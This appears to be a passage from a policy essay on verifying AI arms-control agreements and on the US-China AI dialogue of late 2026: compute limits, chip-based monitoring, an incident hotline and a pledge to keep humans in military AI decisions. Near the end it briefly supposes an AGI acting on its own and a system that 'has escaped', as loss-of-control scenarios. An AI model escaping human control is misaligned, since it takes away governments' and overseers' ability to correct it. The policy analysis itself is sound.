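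Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to play little part in the ordinary economy. They think it would need too many chips and too much power for any state to keep it secret. They also argue that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence, so an agreement wouldn't have to end other technological competition.

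Their two conditions match those in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), in which Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states can control some weapons and not others. Arms control is easier when inspectors can tell military items from civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Inspectors looking for a technology found in every factory might learn a great deal about how a country makes goods such as cars, whereas missile inspectors would learn little about this.

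AI in late 2026 fits these conditions badly. The companies closest to AGI use the same datacenters and staff to train the models they sell and the models that speed up their own research, so an intelligence explosion could begin without a separate superintelligence project. Training a model has also become harder to distinguish from using one, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of tasks and rewarding the successes. Much of the computing in such a training run looks like a model serving customers. Inspectors also can't tell from a chip or a model file whether an army will use it.

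A treaty could make forbidden projects easy to spot by setting a low limit on training compute. If the limit were 10^24 operations, any large training run would violate it, and inspectors would not have to guess the run's purpose. But such a limit would also forbid a great deal of valuable business. A limit far above today's largest runs would barely affect companies, but better algorithms might make it irrelevant by the time anyone reached it. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest for a project much larger than anything commercial, such as a government crash program that gathered most of a country's chips in one place, and weakest for gradual progress by companies, which is how AI has advanced so far.

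### How long the tools would take

Governments could use some of these methods now. Satellites already photograph datacenters, and a government could order its companies to admit foreign inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The six are largely independent, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Baker, Kulp and colleagues caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to break them.

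New chips also take time to replace old ones. Suppose chips with built-in monitoring went on sale three years from now, while the world's AI computing power doubled every year and no old chips wore out. Half of all computing power would have the feature four years from now, and seven-eighths would have it after six. The unmonitored eighth would be eight times as large as today's total stock. Each year of delay would double the computing power that inspectors have to find in some other way, which is a reason to start on chip monitoring well before anyone agrees to a treaty.

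The diplomacy could take as long as the engineering. The 1987 missile treaty took six years to negotiate, including more than a year when the two sides were not meeting. Formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and the treaty came into force in 1997. A treaty between two countries should be quicker than one among more than a hundred, but these precedents suggest that a government hoping for a verified limit by 2032 should already be negotiating.

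### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made little progress through this list. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but announced no agreement. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed it during trade talks in New York. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue.

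The two governments described their agreement in different terms. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House issued a similar statement but replaced "AI" with "SI," for super intelligence, and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use that term. Chinese officials kept saying "AI." Three days after the summit, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua offered to continue the talks with Washington but insisted on a central role for the United Nations, which the American president is reluctant to give it.

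A channel for incidents needs a narrower definition than "AI" or "SI." Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in the same article, asked whether the text defines an incident and who would be on each end of the line. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash could all count as incidents. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called a hotline "a step in the right direction," but thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that an incident like the OpenAI hacks was not a deliberate attack.

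A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be more dependable if technical staff used it every week for minor matters, because neither side would then have to decide during a crisis whether answering looked weak.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a modest form of shared safety research, of the kind least likely to speed up a rival. Bessent also warned against illusions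 about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

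Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. His quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, leave the scope uncertain, because he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of a "major military operation." The first phrase would cover an AI that aims a single anti-aircraft gun, but the second might not cover an afternoon of drone strikes.

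VOA notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. That would be very difficult, because a foreign inspector could not easily tell an officer who weighed each decision from one who approved each within seconds. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

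The Shenzhen understanding, if both armies kept to it, would help most against loss of control, since an AGI that needed a person's approval to fire could do less damage on its own. It would not restrain a government that deliberately ordered an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless the limits are clear. American commanders would be tempted to do the same.

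It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. According to Wallstreetcn, a reporter asked a Chinese spokeswoman in early October when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the question to another department. Taiwan's United Daily News later reported that the two sides had set it for November 27 and were preparing it through their trade negotiations. Those negotiations give the dialogue senior officials and regular meetings, but they also expose it to disputes over tariffs and chips, and the trade truce expires in January.

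Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times preview, thinks Trump feels free to approve such talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Bessent's remarks support Chan's view. In the CNBC interview, Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, but he also called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions a few days before the summit.

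Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make progress there without trusting each other much more than they do now. They could publish a definition of an AI incident, name the offices that will handle reports, and test whether those offices respond by holding a drill in which each side pretends one of its systems has escaped. None of this would require inspections or slow down either country's companies.
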